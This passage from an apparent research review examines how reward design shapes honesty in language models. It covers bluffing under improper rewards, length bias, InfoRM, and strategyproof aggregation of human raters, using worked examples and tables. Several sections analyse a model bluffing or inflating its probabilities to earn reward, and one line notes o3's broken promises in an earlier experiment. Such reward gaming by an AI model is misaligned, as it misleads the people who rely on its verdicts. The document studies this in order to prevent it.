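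Other recent work changes how the model expresses confidence. *RL-ARC* (2026) scores confidence in the reasoning as well as in the answer, and *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) replaces the model's stated confidence score with a readout that gradient descent can train directly.

### Learning first and applying human values afterwards

The choice of reward can also weaken learning in tasks that don't involve stating a confidence. Missing a case of pneumonia is much worse than a false alarm, so engineers often train a classifier with a larger penalty for missed cases. Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) found in *Misaligned by Design* that this can make the classifier worse, even when its errors are scored with the same larger penalty.

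They compared two ways of making one class 99 times as important as any other. One put the weights into the training loss. The other trained on the ordinary logarithmic loss, which is proper, and applied the weights to the predicted probabilities afterwards. The table gives the average weighted loss on test images over five runs, so lower is better.

| Emphasised class | Weights in training | Weights applied afterwards |
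|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia (chest X-rays) | 0.805 | 0.749 |
| Pneumothorax (chest X-rays) | 0.370 | 0.347 |
| Infiltration (chest X-rays) | 0.214 | 0.211 |
| Cat (CIFAR-10 photographs) | 0.033 | 0.024 |
| Maple tree (CIFAR-100 photographs) | 0.188 | 0.159 |

The value of the final classifications improved less, by 0% to 6%. The adjustment afterwards was necessary, because without it the unweighted model did worse than the weighted one.

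Autor and colleagues explain the result by separating what a classifier learns from how it acts on that knowledge. With two classes weighted 99 to 1, the best prediction is 92% for a patient with a 10% risk and 99% for one with a 50% risk. Because these predictions are so similar, learning to tell the patients apart does little to reduce the weighted loss. If an X-ray divides patients with a 50% risk into two equal groups with risks of 10% and 90%, the information removes 53% of the ordinary loss but only 31% of the weighted loss.

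For rare conditions, however, the same calculation can show that weighting strengthens the incentive to learn. Pneumonia made up about 0.3% of the training data. Suppose an X-ray picks out one patient in twenty, with a risk of 5%, and leaves the others with a risk of about 0.05%. Using that information removes 30% of the ordinary loss and 53% of the weighted loss. Autor and colleagues acknowledge that weights can increase the value of learning at extreme probabilities. The two-class argument therefore doesn't fully explain their main example, which has many classes. Training may also be noisier when a few rare images carry most of the weight, and this could be part of the explanation.

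The two-step design would train a language model to state honest probabilities, then use a separate rule to choose the response that people value most. For the reviewer who thinks a proof has an 80% chance of being correct, a rule based on the invented raters' values would still output "correct". The responses now earn the highest marks possible given what the model knows, and the underlying probability is honest. But a reader who sees only the verdict still gets a bluff, because it leaves out the 20% chance that the proof is wrong.

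The designer could display the probability or use a rule that withholds answers more often than the raters would like. The second choice lowers the raters' marks, so the loss now comes from the final rule instead of from training. This is still better, because the designer can change the rule without retraining the model. But if the developer later trains the whole system on the raters' marks, that training will reward the model for inflating its probabilities so that the rule lets more answers through.

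The design also needs a list of possible outcomes and a value for each response under each outcome. A diagnosis meets this requirement better than an essay does, because people also judge an essay by its tone, detail and organisation.

Damani and colleagues tested a method for estimating confidence that trains a second model to predict whether the plain model's answers are right. Accuracy on HotpotQA stayed at 63.0%, and calibration error was 0.07, against 0.03 for RLCR. On mathematics, the second model separated right answers from wrong ones better than RLCR's stated confidence did. On other datasets, its calibration was somewhat worse than RLCR's after HotpotQA training and clearly worse after mathematics training. The method leaves the first model's training unchanged, but it requires training and running a second large model.

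### Removing length and style

Some constraints aim to make a reward robust rather than to make honesty the best strategy. They often target length, because learned rewards often favour longer responses that are no more helpful. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) describes one correction that trains a reward model with two outputs to separate the effect of length from the rest of the preference.

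How much agreement a length correction loses depends on what it removes. If ratings have a correlation of 0.4 with length, a reward that is uncorrelated with length can correlate with the ratings at no more than √(1 − 0.4²) ≈ 0.92. This limit applies whether raters like length itself or like complete answers, which tend to be longer. A narrower correction would only stop the reward from rising when a response gets longer without adding content. It could still reward complete answers, but someone would have to decide what counts as content.

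A correction can improve agreement with human raters when it removes something they don't care about. Rewriting reviews in a uniform style did this for the text metric GEM. But no correction for length or style stops a bluff that is as long and polished as an honest answer.

### Compressing away irrelevant features

Miao and colleagues' reward model, InfoRM, learns which features to remove instead of having them chosen in advance. It converts each response into a list of numbers with some random noise, and calculates the reward from those numbers alone. Training favours numbers that predict which response the raters chose, and penalises any other information about the response. This approach is called an information bottleneck.

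The table shows how often InfoRM and a standard reward model picked the preferred or correct response, averaged over versions built on four language models. The training data came from the same sources as the two Anthropic test sets.

| Test set | Standard | InfoRM | Change across the four models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Helpful | 73.8% | 73.8% | −0.3 to +0.2 |
| Anthropic Harmless | 72.4% | 73.0% | −0.4 to +2.4 |
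| RewardBench | 70.3% | 72.6% | +1.2 to +3.8 |
| RM-Bench | 62.6% | 63.3% | +0.4 to +1.2 |
| TruthfulQA | 46.6% | 49.3% | +0.6 to +6.2 |
| HelpSteer | 59.3% | 61.6% | +0.8 to +3.0 |

The restriction barely reduced performance on familiar data and improved it on all four unfamiliar test sets, for every language model. One of those sets, HelpSteer, consists of human ratings, so at least some of the gain is in agreement with people. The average gain on unfamiliar data was 3.5 points for Llama 2, whose standard reward model was the weakest there, and 1.2 points for Qwen 2.5, whose standard model was the strongest. Similarly, a shape constraint helps when ratings are few, but helps less as the unconstrained fit improves.

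Miao and colleagues then trained language models on the rewards and had GPT-4 compare the responses. With Qwen 2.5 on harmlessness prompts, InfoRM's model won 70% of comparisons against the standard reward's model and lost 6%. But the standard reward's model was trained without the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. Against a model trained on the standard reward with that penalty, InfoRM's model won 30% and lost 38%. On helpfulness prompts, it still won 62% and lost 15%.

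No people rated these responses, so the experiment doesn't show whether agreement with humans persisted after training. GPT-4 also identified the responses that had exploited the reward by checking for excessive caution, irrelevance and repetition, so it could have missed confident false answers.

InfoRM is designed to remove information that doesn't help predict the raters' choices. If raters prefer a confident guess to an admission of ignorance, confidence helps predict their choices, so InfoRM isn't designed to remove it. A reward model can therefore agree better with raters on new data without becoming more resistant to bluffing.

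### One reward for raters who disagree

Even a free fit usually gives every response a single number, which restricts the preferences it can represent. If A's reward is higher than B's, and B's is higher than C's, then A's must be higher than C's. The majority preferences of a group can violate this even when each person is consistent. Suppose equal numbers of raters rank three responses A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A.

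No reward can match all three majorities, because they form a cycle. A rule that predicts each pair separately agrees with 67% of the raters' choices, while a ranking can at best match two majorities and one minority, which is 56% of the choices. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a two-thirds majority requires the preferred response to score ln 2 higher, so the score differences around the cycle would have to add up to 3 ln 2, or about 2.1. But for any reward these differences add up to zero, and the best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three responses the same score.

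Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, study how this loss depends on the features a reward model can use. They split the excess error exactly into the loss from features too coarse to tell some responses apart and the loss from forcing the remaining preferences into one reward. If the features treat A and C as identical, the pooled preferences in the example become even and fit a constant reward perfectly, so all the error comes from the features. If the features distinguish all three responses, the total error is the same, but all of it comes from the circle.

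Dong and colleagues conclude that richer features can make the overall fit worse, and in their experiments on jokes, sushi and synthetic preferences, the total error was often lowest with an intermediate number of features. But a reward with more features doesn't have to depend on the extra ones, so if the coarse features can be calculated from the fine ones, as the theory assumes, the best possible total error cannot rise. Any increase must come from something else, such as too few comparisons, an imperfect fit or a limit on the rewards allowed. The experiments on real data measured error on the full datasets, so they don't show how well the rewards would predict new choices. They also didn't test the responses of a model trained on the rewards.

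In return for this loss, a single reward gives a consistent direction for improvement. A system that followed majority votes among the three groups of raters above could replace B with A, A with C and C with B, winning two thirds of the votes each time and ending where it started. A single reward prevents such cycles, but it also hides the disagreement that produced them. If a study measures the agreement lost by requiring honesty only against the best free reward, it leaves out whatever agreement the free reward had already lost by using one number.

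## What is lost when the raters themselves may lie?

Suppose three raters score the same response, and their true scores are 4, 5 and 9. The mean, 6, has the smallest total squared error, 4 + 1 + 9 = 14, but the third rater can raise it to 6.33 by reporting 10. The same rater cannot raise the median, which stays at 5 for any report of 5 or more and falls for any report below 5. Similarly, the first rater cannot lower the median. The median is therefore strategyproof for raters who want the result as close as possible to their own score, but its total squared error is higher, at 1 + 0 + 16 = 17.

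A median is never more than one standard deviation from the mean, so its squared error is at most twice the minimum, which the mean achieves. The ratio is nearly two when 51 raters give a response 10 and 50 give it 0. Feldman and Wilf (2011), in *Strategyproof Location on a Network and the mini-Sum-of-Squares Objective*, proved that no deterministic strategyproof rule has a better guarantee. They also described a strategyproof lottery that uses the mean half the time and a randomly drawn rater's score otherwise, with an expected error of 1.5 times the minimum. If the third rater reports 10 instead of 9, the mean moves a third of a point closer to 9, but the lottery may also draw that rater and return 10. These effects cancel on average, so the rater gains nothing by exaggerating. In the example, the lottery's expected error is 21, which is higher than the median's error.

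The median's error is 3 higher than the mean's when raters report honestly to both. If scores must lie between 0 and 10 and all three raters manipulate the mean, the first reports 0, the third reports 10, and the second gets a mean of exactly 5 by reporting 5, which is the same result as the median's. If only the third rater lies, the mean's error against the true scores is 14.3, still better than the median's. If only the first lies, by reporting 0, the mean's error is 19.3, which is worse than the median's.

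This equilibrium is a kind of median. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) describes a theorem by Moulin that if raters each prefer results closer to their own ideal, every efficient strategyproof rule that treats all n of them alike is the median of their scores and n − 1 fixed numbers. When three raters manipulate the mean on a 0–10 scale, the result is such a median, with fixed numbers 3.33 and 6.67.

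### A median can bring back the bluff

Protecting the reward against raters who lie can conflict with protecting it against the reviewer. Suppose half of all proofs are correct, and three raters each propose scores for a right verdict, a wrong verdict and "I don't know".

| | Right verdict | Wrong verdict | "I don't know" | Expected score of a guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
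| Rater 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Rater 3 | 10 | 4 | 7 | 7 |
| Mean | 8.67 | 2.67 | 5.67 | 5.67 |
| Median | 10 | 4 | 5 | 7 |

Each rater's table is proper, and so is the mean, because any average of proper tables is proper. Taking the median of each column instead gives a bluffing profit of 2. A developer could replace the medians with the nearest proper table, but each final score would then depend on what raters reported for the other scores, which might give them a new reason to lie. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (2026) proves a related impossibility. For many sets of logically linked questions, no rule can be non-manipulable, treat raters equally, be neutral between answers, and always produce consistent answers.

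### How one rater can mislead a reward

In training, raters usually compare responses and care about what the finished system does. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) models this with k raters who have different preferences. Each rater's true reward is a weighted sum of known features of the response. Each rater sees a fixed set of response pairs and picks one response from each pair, with Bradley–Terry probabilities based on either the true weights or false ones. The developer then picks a policy (a rule for choosing responses), aiming to maximize the average of the raters' true rewards, which economists call social welfare.

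Their proof that existing methods are not strategyproof uses two raters and two responses:

| | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| Rater 1's true reward | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Rater 2's true reward | 0.5 | 0 |
| Rater 1's false report | 0 | 0.75 |

If both raters are honest, A has a higher average reward than B, 0.5 against 0.375. Rater 1's lie lowers A's apparent average to 0.25, so the system chooses B and rater 1 gets 0.75 instead of 0.5. Rater 1 can therefore manipulate a method that maximises average reward. In a variant where rater 2 gets 0.375 from B, the same lie also manipulates MaxMin-RLHF, which maximises the reward of the worst-off rater.

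A single liar can also destroy almost all the welfare. Suppose ten raters each get 1 from response A and nothing from B, while an eleventh gets 0.01 from B and nothing from A. Response B also has a feature that nobody cares about, such as British spelling. If the method accepts rewards slightly above 10, the eleventh rater can claim to value that spelling at more than 10 and outweigh the other ten, which cuts the raters' total reward from 10 to 0.01. This works only because the method lets a rater claim far more than the honest raters feel. If the ten had valued A at the maximum the method accepts, one liar could not have outweighed them.

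### Why a strategyproof method can do k times worse

A strategyproof method would prevent these lies, but Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that it can perform very badly even with unlimited comparisons. Their proof treats the problem as an election in which the system must choose one of several responses. Each rater values a favourite at 1, a second choice at just under 1, and everything else at nearly 0.

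According to the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a deterministic voting rule that can elect at least three candidates is strategyproof only if it is a dictatorship, meaning that it always follows the same voter. Suppose a rule for choosing responses always follows the first of ten raters, who likes B best and A almost as much, while the other nine like A best and B least. The rule chooses B, which has an average reward of about 0.1, when A would have given nearly 1. A rule that only ever chooses between two fixed responses does even worse when neither is among any rater's top two.

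"k times worse" therefore means that the average reward to raters is 1/k of what it could have been, or a tenth with ten raters. It does not describe squared error or preference accuracy. Kleine Buening and colleagues specify in the published abstract that this is a worst case. A dictatorship loses nothing when all raters agree and loses most when it passes over a compromise that suits everyone almost perfectly.

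Kleine Buening and colleagues extend the bound to lotteries with another example, in which each rater has a favourite that nobody else values and all share the same second choice. Following a randomly drawn rater again gives an average of 0.1. But this example does not rule out every lottery. A developer could draw a random rater and let that rater choose from a random half of the responses. The rater still does best by being honest, because they cannot influence which half is drawn. The shared second choice now wins a quarter of the time, which raises the average to about 0.3. This lottery also does poorly if each rater has ten private favourites of nearly equal value, because the random half almost always contains one of them and the average returns to about 0.1. The published example is therefore not enough to establish the bound for lotteries, though the deterministic bound is secure.

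### The pessimistic median

Kleine Buening and colleagues also offer a method that does much better under extra assumptions. It has four steps:

1. Fit a separate reward to each rater's choices.
2. Around each fit, form the set of all rewards that are reasonably consistent with that rater's choices.
3. Take one reward from each set and find the median weight of each feature separately. Repeat this for every possible selection to get a set of median rewards.
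4. Give each policy the lowest value that any of these median rewards assigns to it, and choose the policy with the highest value.

The last step makes the method pessimistic, so that it avoids policies whose apparent value rests on poorly measured preferences.

The main assumption is that the average feature values policies can achieve form a box, so the developer can set each feature without affecting the others. The best policy then raises every feature whose median weight is positive and lowers every feature whose median weight is negative. In effect, raters vote on the direction of each feature, so exaggerating a weight doesn't change the vote. If the developer knew the reported weights exactly, the method would be fully strategyproof.

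With finite data, honesty is only approximately a rater's best strategy, because an honest rater's choices can by chance suggest the opposite of their preference. Suppose a rater gives a feature a weight of 0.1 and compares 100 pairs of responses that differ only in that feature, by one unit. If the rater is honest, they choose the response with more of the feature 52.5% of the time, so there is about a 27% chance that most of their 100 choices favour less of it. The rater can remove this risk by always choosing the response with more of the feature, but they gain little because they barely care about it.

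In general, a rater's gain from lying is at most proportional to √(d/n), ignoring logarithms, where d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons per rater. Quadrupling the number of comparisons therefore halves the bound. The bound also contains a coverage term, which is large if the comparisons reveal little about how the rater values some policy. To keep this term small, the comparisons must be informative about every policy, because a lie could lead to any of them.

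The bound on lost welfare has two terms. The first is proportional to √(d/k), where k is the number of raters, so it shrinks as raters are added. The second is proportional to k√(d/n) times a coverage term for the best policy only, where n is the number of comparisons each rater answers. Going from 10 to 40 raters halves the first term but quadruples the second, unless each rater also answers 16 times as many comparisons. The factor k in the second term may come from the proof rather than the method. It remains even when all raters have identical preferences, although a median can't move further than the largest error in the numbers it combines.

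### Why the bad bound and the good one agree

The two results concern different sets of possible policies. In the election, features compete because choosing one response excludes the others, whereas a policy in a box can provide all three features if three raters each want a different one. *Strategyproof Aggregation in Euclidean Spaces* (2026) confirms that taking the median in each dimension stays strategyproof, but *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* points out that the result can fall outside the possible outcomes when the dimensions share a budget. For example, if three raters each want to split the budget evenly between a different two of three projects, the median for every project is half the budget, and the total is one and a half budgets. Features of responses to real prompts often compete in this way, for instance brevity and detail.

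Even in a box, the loss does not always vanish as raters are added. The proof by Kleine Buening and colleagues treats the median weight as approaching the mean, which is true for symmetric preferences but not for skewed ones. Suppose 60% of raters give a feature a weight of 1 and 40% give it −2, and the feature can range from −1 to 1. The median is 1, so the method sets the feature to 1, and raters get −0.2 on average. Setting it to −1 would give them 0.2, so the loss is 0.4 however many raters take part.

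### What a vote loses on real preferences

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) avoids the election's worst case by restricting both preferences and decisions. Each person's reward is again a weighted sum of features, and the system decides between two options at a time. Any rule that settles each pair by a vote is then strategyproof, as long as an extra vote for an option never makes that option less likely to be chosen. One such rule decides each pair as a randomly drawn person would. In theory its loss has no limit, because a majority with weak preferences can overrule a minority with strong ones.

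The loss was moderate on real preferences. The table shows the share of achievable welfare that this rule lost, with welfare measured as the gain over a coin toss between the options. The margin is the average gap between the shares of people on the two sides of a question.

| Choices about | Margin | Welfare lost |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 0.66 | 15.7% |
| Language-model responses | 0.60 | 26.0% |
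| Food donations | 0.52 | 31.0% |
| Trolley problems | 0.41 | 41.8% |

Another strategyproof rule might lose less. If people split 80 to 20 on a question and all care equally about the answer, letting a randomly chosen person decide loses 40% of the achievable welfare, while a majority vote loses none. The trolley figure may also be too high. The preferences fitted to that dataset predicted new choices worse than a coin toss would (a log loss of 1.005, against 0.69 for the coin), so some of the apparent disagreement is probably noise.

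Wojtowicz and colleagues also show that ordinary RLHF, which pools all choices, approaches such a vote if raters always choose the response they prefer and the system later faces the same kinds of pairs. But when honest choices are noisy, a rater can gain by choosing more consistently than an honest rater would.

This protection disappears when a system picks the best of several responses. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) attributes this to RLHF implicitly ranking responses by Borda count, the number of comparisons each one wins. Suppose two raters rank four responses A, B, C, D and a third ranks them B, A, C, D. A wins 8 comparisons and B wins 7. If the third rater falsely claims that A is worse than C and D, A drops to 6 wins and B comes first.

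### Payments and audits

Payments can avoid the factor-k bound, because the theorem behind it assumes that no money changes hands. Under the classic scheme, each participant pays for the loss that their report causes the others. In the example with two raters, rater 1's lie lowers rater 2's reward by 0.5, so rater 1 pays 0.5 and keeps 0.25, less than the 0.5 they would get by being honest. With honest reports, the system can choose the response with the highest welfare. *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (2024) develops payments for a platform that combines several parties' rewards, and shows that these payments keep truthful reporting approximately optimal when the inputs contain errors. Payments suit organisations that share a model better than they suit hired raters, who expect to receive money. Kleine Buening and colleagues think payments are often impractical.

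Developers can also pay raters for agreeing with one another. In *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement*, Yu (2026) compares each rater's ranking with that of one randomly drawn peer and pays according to Kendall's tau. Honesty is the best strategy under several standard models, including one in which every ranking is a noisy copy of a common ranking. But a rater who knows that most peers have the opposite taste could earn more by reporting that taste instead of their own. The payment also has to outweigh whatever the rater would gain by lying to change the system.

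Audits need questions with known answers. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, mix such questions into the work and pay a bonus to raters who pass. Their theory implies that these questions should have nearly certain answers and the same format as the ordinary ones. In experiments, they revealed raters' behaviour better than traditional checks that tell people which answer to give. *Users as Annotators* (2025) extends the idea to unpaid users by showing them responses from a stronger and a weaker model. Ratings from users who seldom prefer the stronger model's responses get less weight or none.

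Both audits detect careless raters better than strategic ones. A rater who wants a system to favour a political view can answer every checkable question honestly and lie only on contested questions, which have no certain answer.

### How often people misreport

The clearest evidence of strategic feedback comes from users of recommendation systems. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) had 750 people use a music player. Those told that the algorithm mainly learned from "likes" and "dislikes" used these buttons 1.9 times as often as those told that it mainly learned from listening time. People also behaved differently if they expected personalized recommendations afterwards. In a survey, nearly half reported acting strategically on real platforms, for example by ignoring content they liked to avoid getting too much of it. Paid raters have less reason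 to do this, because they may never use the system they help to train.

The aggregation rule matters too. *Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems* (Puppe and Rollmann, 2021) reports a laboratory experiment in which people voted on how to divide a budget. Under the mean, people made extreme proposals, as theory predicts, when the best strategy was easy to see. Under a version of the median, where theory predicts that people will often vote honestly, the results were mixed.

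Unreliability is better documented than lying among raters who supply training data. When Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed the most inconsistent raters from RLHF data in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, the majority's verdict on whether content was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. This does not show that anyone lied, but it does show that unreliable ratings can change the result of a majority vote on a yes-or-no question, even though such a vote is already strategyproof.

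## How much manipulation resistance is worth paying for?

If a developer uses a reward only once, to grade responses that already exist, resistance to manipulation has no value because nobody can change the responses. The best reward is then the one that agrees most closely with the raters. But if people or systems can adapt to the reward, the developer should judge it by the quality of what users get after that adaptation. Agreement with raters on honest responses only partly determines that quality.

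### An editor who relies on the reviews

Suppose an editor uses the proof reviews from the earlier example to decide which proofs to check before publication. Checking a proof takes 2 hours, and publishing a flawed one leads to 15 hours of corrections.

When reviewers are honest, they call half of the proofs correct and are wrong about 10% of those. Publishing these proofs unchecked loses 1.5 hours on average, which is less than the 2 hours a check takes. When the reviewer is silent, 20% of proofs are flawed, so the editor checks them. The editor also checks the proofs that reviewers call flawed. The average time lost per proof is 0.5 × 1.5 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.75 hours.

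Under the free fit, reviewers who know nothing write "correct" instead of "I don't know". As a result, 90% of the reviews say "correct", and 14.4% of those are wrong. Publishing these proofs unchecked would lose about 2.2 hours per proof on average, so the editor checks every proof, which takes 2 hours each. An editor with no reviews would do the same, so the bluffing has made the reviews worthless. An editor who didn't notice the change and still trusted "correct" would spend 2.15 hours per proof.

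This does not show up in the ratings. The free fit still matches the raters' averages exactly, and the average mark rises from 6.0 to 7.2. The nearest proper table is 1.91 squared points from the raters, but with a small margin in favour of silence, it keeps ignorant reviewers honest and the editor's loss at 1.75 hours.

### When a small profit does no harm

Many people dislike lying or fear being caught. If making a false claim of knowledge feels as bad to a reviewer as losing one point, a bluffing profit of 1 is harmless, because the reviewer gains nothing overall. The designer then needs to remove only 2 of the 3 points of profit, and the loss of agreement with the raters falls from 1.91 to 0.85.

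In this example, removing more of the profit from bluffing than is needed to keep reviewers honest also weakens their incentive to read the proof. Under the nearest proper table, reading raises a reviewer's expected score by 1.51 points. Under the table that leaves a profit of 1, it raises the expected score of a reviewer who won't bluff by 2.34 points, because silence earns less and rightly answering "correct" earns more.

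The right tolerance is harder to choose when reviewers differ. Suppose their costs of lying are spread evenly between 0 and 3 points, so that a remaining profit of ε leads a share ε/3 of the ignorant reviewers to bluff. Suppose also that the designer considers each bluff as bad as h squared points of disagreement with the raters. Ignorant reviewers write 40% of the reviews, so the total to minimise is

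(3 − ε)²/4.72 + 0.4 × h × ε/3.

If h is 5, the best ε is about 1.4, and nearly half of the ignorant reviewers bluff. If h is 9.5 or more, the designer should remove the whole profit.

### Why training leaves little cost of lying

A language model in training may have nothing like a reviewer's reluctance to lie, because the algorithm tries many responses and reinforces whichever score well, honest or not. The usual penalty for straying from the starting model does act as a cost. If b is the strength of this penalty, the policy with the highest penalised reward multiplies the starting odds of a bluff against silence by

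e^(bluffing profit / b).

Suppose the starting model bluffs in 10% of the cases where it doesn't know the answer. If a bluff earns 1 point more than silence, the best policy bluffs in 23% of these cases when b is 1, 86% when b is 0.25 and more than 99.9% when b is 0.1. At b = 0.1, bluffing rises to 23% even if a bluff earns only 0.1 more than silence, and falls to about 4% if silence earns 0.1 more than a bluff.

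A profit is therefore tolerable only if it is small compared with b, and developers often want a weak penalty so that the model can improve. The penalty also discourages unfamiliar responses whether or not they are honest, so a starting model that already bluffs most of the time is penalized very little for continuing. Training for honesty might add a penalty for lying itself, but the broken promises in the o3 experiment described earlier are a reason for caution.

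Manipulation may be getting easier for people too. In *How Strategic Agents Respond* (2025), GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 recommended how people should divide their effort to raise their scores from a classifier. The models didn't have the exact scoring function, yet in most settings their advice raised scores as much as the theoretical best response did. Some of the advice required more effort than the higher score was worth.

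### How much weight a manipulable signal deserves

A proper table can remove the reason to bluff because the grader eventually compares the verdict with the truth. Many other signals of quality have no such check. For example, raters may reasonably prefer a detailed answer, but a system can add detail without knowing more. Economists have studied how much weight a score should give such signals.

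Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, consider a designer who sees one signal x from each person and wants to estimate an underlying quality η. The designer announces a score, βx plus a constant. People want high scores, and a bigger distortion costs them disproportionately more, so they show

x = η + mβγ.

Here γ is a person's ability to manipulate the signal, and m measures how easy manipulation is for everyone. People distort the signal more when the designer gives it more weight, β.

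If everyone were equally able to manipulate, manipulation would add the same amount to every signal, and the designer could subtract it. People would waste effort, but the score would be as accurate as before. The score becomes less accurate when abilities differ, because a high signal may come from high quality or from skilful manipulation.

In Frankel and Kartik's numerical example, m is 1, quality and ability both have a variance of 1, and they are uncorrelated. With the best constant, the squared error after people respond is

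(1 − β)² + β⁴.

The first term is the error from giving true differences in quality too little weight. The second is the error from manipulation, which grows quickly with β because people distort the signal in proportion to β and the score then multiplies that distortion by β. The table compares the error from this formula with the error on honest data, using the best constant in each case.

| Weight on the signal | How the designer chose it | Error on honest data | Error after people respond |
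|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Ignores the signal | 1 | 1 |
| 0.59 | Minimises the error after the response | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| 0.68 | Refits until the weight stops changing | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| 1 | Free fit to honest data | 0 | 1 |

The free fit has no error on honest data, but once people respond, it is as inaccurate as ignoring the signal. The best weight has an error of 0.17 on honest data, but its error after people respond is 71% lower than the free fit's. Some manipulation remains, because only a weight of zero would eliminate it in this model.

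Refitting the score to manipulated data leads to a weight of 0.68, which is still too high. Because that weight already fits the current data best, lowering it slightly would barely worsen the fit but would noticeably reduce manipulation. The designer therefore has to commit to a weight that looks wrong, since after people respond to a weight of 0.59, a new regression suggests 0.74. A developer who regularly refits a reward to new ratings will likewise be tempted to adopt the weight that fits best.

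As manipulation becomes easier without limit, the best weight falls to zero. In some cases, though, it should exceed the free fit's. If people with low quality are the most skilled manipulators, as when sellers of poor products buy the most fake reviews, mild manipulation narrows the differences between signals, and the designer may need a weight above 1 to restore them. Frankel and Kartik assume that the designer cares about quality and not about the skill behind the manipulation. If that skill were valuable enough in itself, the result could reverse.

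### Several signals, and who reads the score

*Scoring Strategic Agents* (Ball, 2019) extends this kind of model to several signals, which can differ in how hard they are to distort. An intermediary, such as a credit bureau, combines the signals into a score, and a lender sees only the score. One signal might be how much of their credit limits borrowers use, which borrowers can lower by spreading their spending over several cards without becoming any safer to lend to.

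The most accurate linear score gives some signals less weight, and others more, than the lender would choose after seeing them. Under Ball's simplifying assumption about how the signals' errors are related, a signal loses more weight if people differ more in their ability to distort it. It also loses more if it is more informative about quality, because the lender would otherwise rely on it heavily and give people a strong reason to distort it.

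The other signals gain weight because the lender interprets the score. If every weight were low, the lender would react more strongly to each point of the score, and the incentive to manipulate would return. Hiding the separate signals prevents the lender from correcting for any one that is underweighted.

This problem disappears when the decision-maker can commit to a rule. Ball shows that accuracy then improves further and that each weight is lower than in the best score for a lender. A developer who trains a system directly on a reward has made this kind of commitment, because the algorithm uses the number as it is. A developer who publishes scores for customers to interpret is closer to the credit bureau. The best reward for training may therefore give every manipulable feature less weight than the best published score does.

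### A field experiment in Kenya

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight tested the theory on people who had money at stake. They described the method and first results in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020) and revised the results in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2025). They set their rule's weights to minimise the squared error that remains after people have adjusted their behaviour.

A simulation in the revised paper shows how much a rule's fit to honest data can differ from its fit once people respond to it. One of three behaviours predicts the outcome well but is easy to manipulate, and half of the simulated people are ten times as good at manipulation as the rest. Ordinary regression has a squared error of 0.25 on honest data and 4,198 once people respond, while the robust rule has errors of 7.27 and 6.86 respectively. Refitting the ordinary regression to the manipulated data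 reduces its error to 1,491, but the next refit raises it to 4,215, and further refits keep alternating in this way.

For the experiment, 1,557 people in Nairobi installed an app that recorded how they used their phones, much as lenders in Kenya do to judge applicants. The experiment then had three parts:

1. In some weeks, participants had no reason to change their behaviour. These weeks showed how phone use predicted income, intelligence and other characteristics that participants had reported or that the researchers had tested.
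2. In other weeks, the app paid participants for one randomly chosen behaviour, such as 12 shillings for every incoming call. Their responses showed how costly each behaviour was to manipulate.
3. Finally, the app offered up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) for using the phone like, for example, a high earner. It chose at random between a standard rule and a robust one, and either showed participants the formula or kept it secret.

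The standard rule used LASSO, a regression with a penalty that keeps only the most useful inputs. Both kinds of rule used at most three behaviours so that people could understand the rules. The table shows how much each rule for income paid per action.

| Behaviour | Estimated cost of manipulation | Standard rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts sent | 0.035 | −0.395 cents | −0.107 cents |
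| Texts received | 0.037 | 0.065 cents | 0 |
| Evening texts | 0.057 | 0 | −0.121 cents |
| Calls made | 0.480 | 0.625 cents | 0.542 cents |

The pattern is close to what the theory predicts. Calls, which are harder to manipulate, kept 87% of their weight, while texts sent kept 27%. Excluding the most easily manipulated behaviours would have discarded useful information, and in the researchers' simulations doing so sometimes made predictions worse.

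The next table pools all the characteristics. The error is the square root of the average squared difference between the reward the rule gave and the reward it should have given.

| Situation | Standard rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| No incentives | $3.66 | $3.74 |
| Incentives, formula secret | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Incentives, formula disclosed | $4.64 | $4.13 |

The robust rule was 8 cents less accurate when people had no reason to respond, and 51 cents more accurate when they knew the formula. The 51-cent advantage is statistically significant (p = 0.021), but the rule's 7-cent advantage when the formula was secret could be chance (p = 0.089). Its squared error is 0.57 higher on honest behaviour and 4.48 lower when the formula is disclosed. A designer who cares about average squared error should therefore prefer the robust rule if more than about 11% of people know the formula and respond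 to it, assuming the rest behave as they did without incentives.

Secrecy protected the standard rule because people guessed badly. When the formula was secret, 61% of the estimated changes in behaviour went in the wrong direction, compared with about a quarter when it was disclosed. A language model in training isn't shown a formula either, but it gets a score for every attempt, often many thousands of times, so the disclosed rule is probably the better comparison.

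The experiment is better evidence for the general approach than for any particular number. Phone use explained less than 3% of the variation in income, so paying everyone the same amount would have been almost as accurate as the standard rule even without manipulation. The two disclosed rules did not differ significantly for income alone. The researchers' model predicted an error of $7.78 for the disclosed standard rule, far above the actual $4.64. Its prediction of $4.02 for the robust rule was close.

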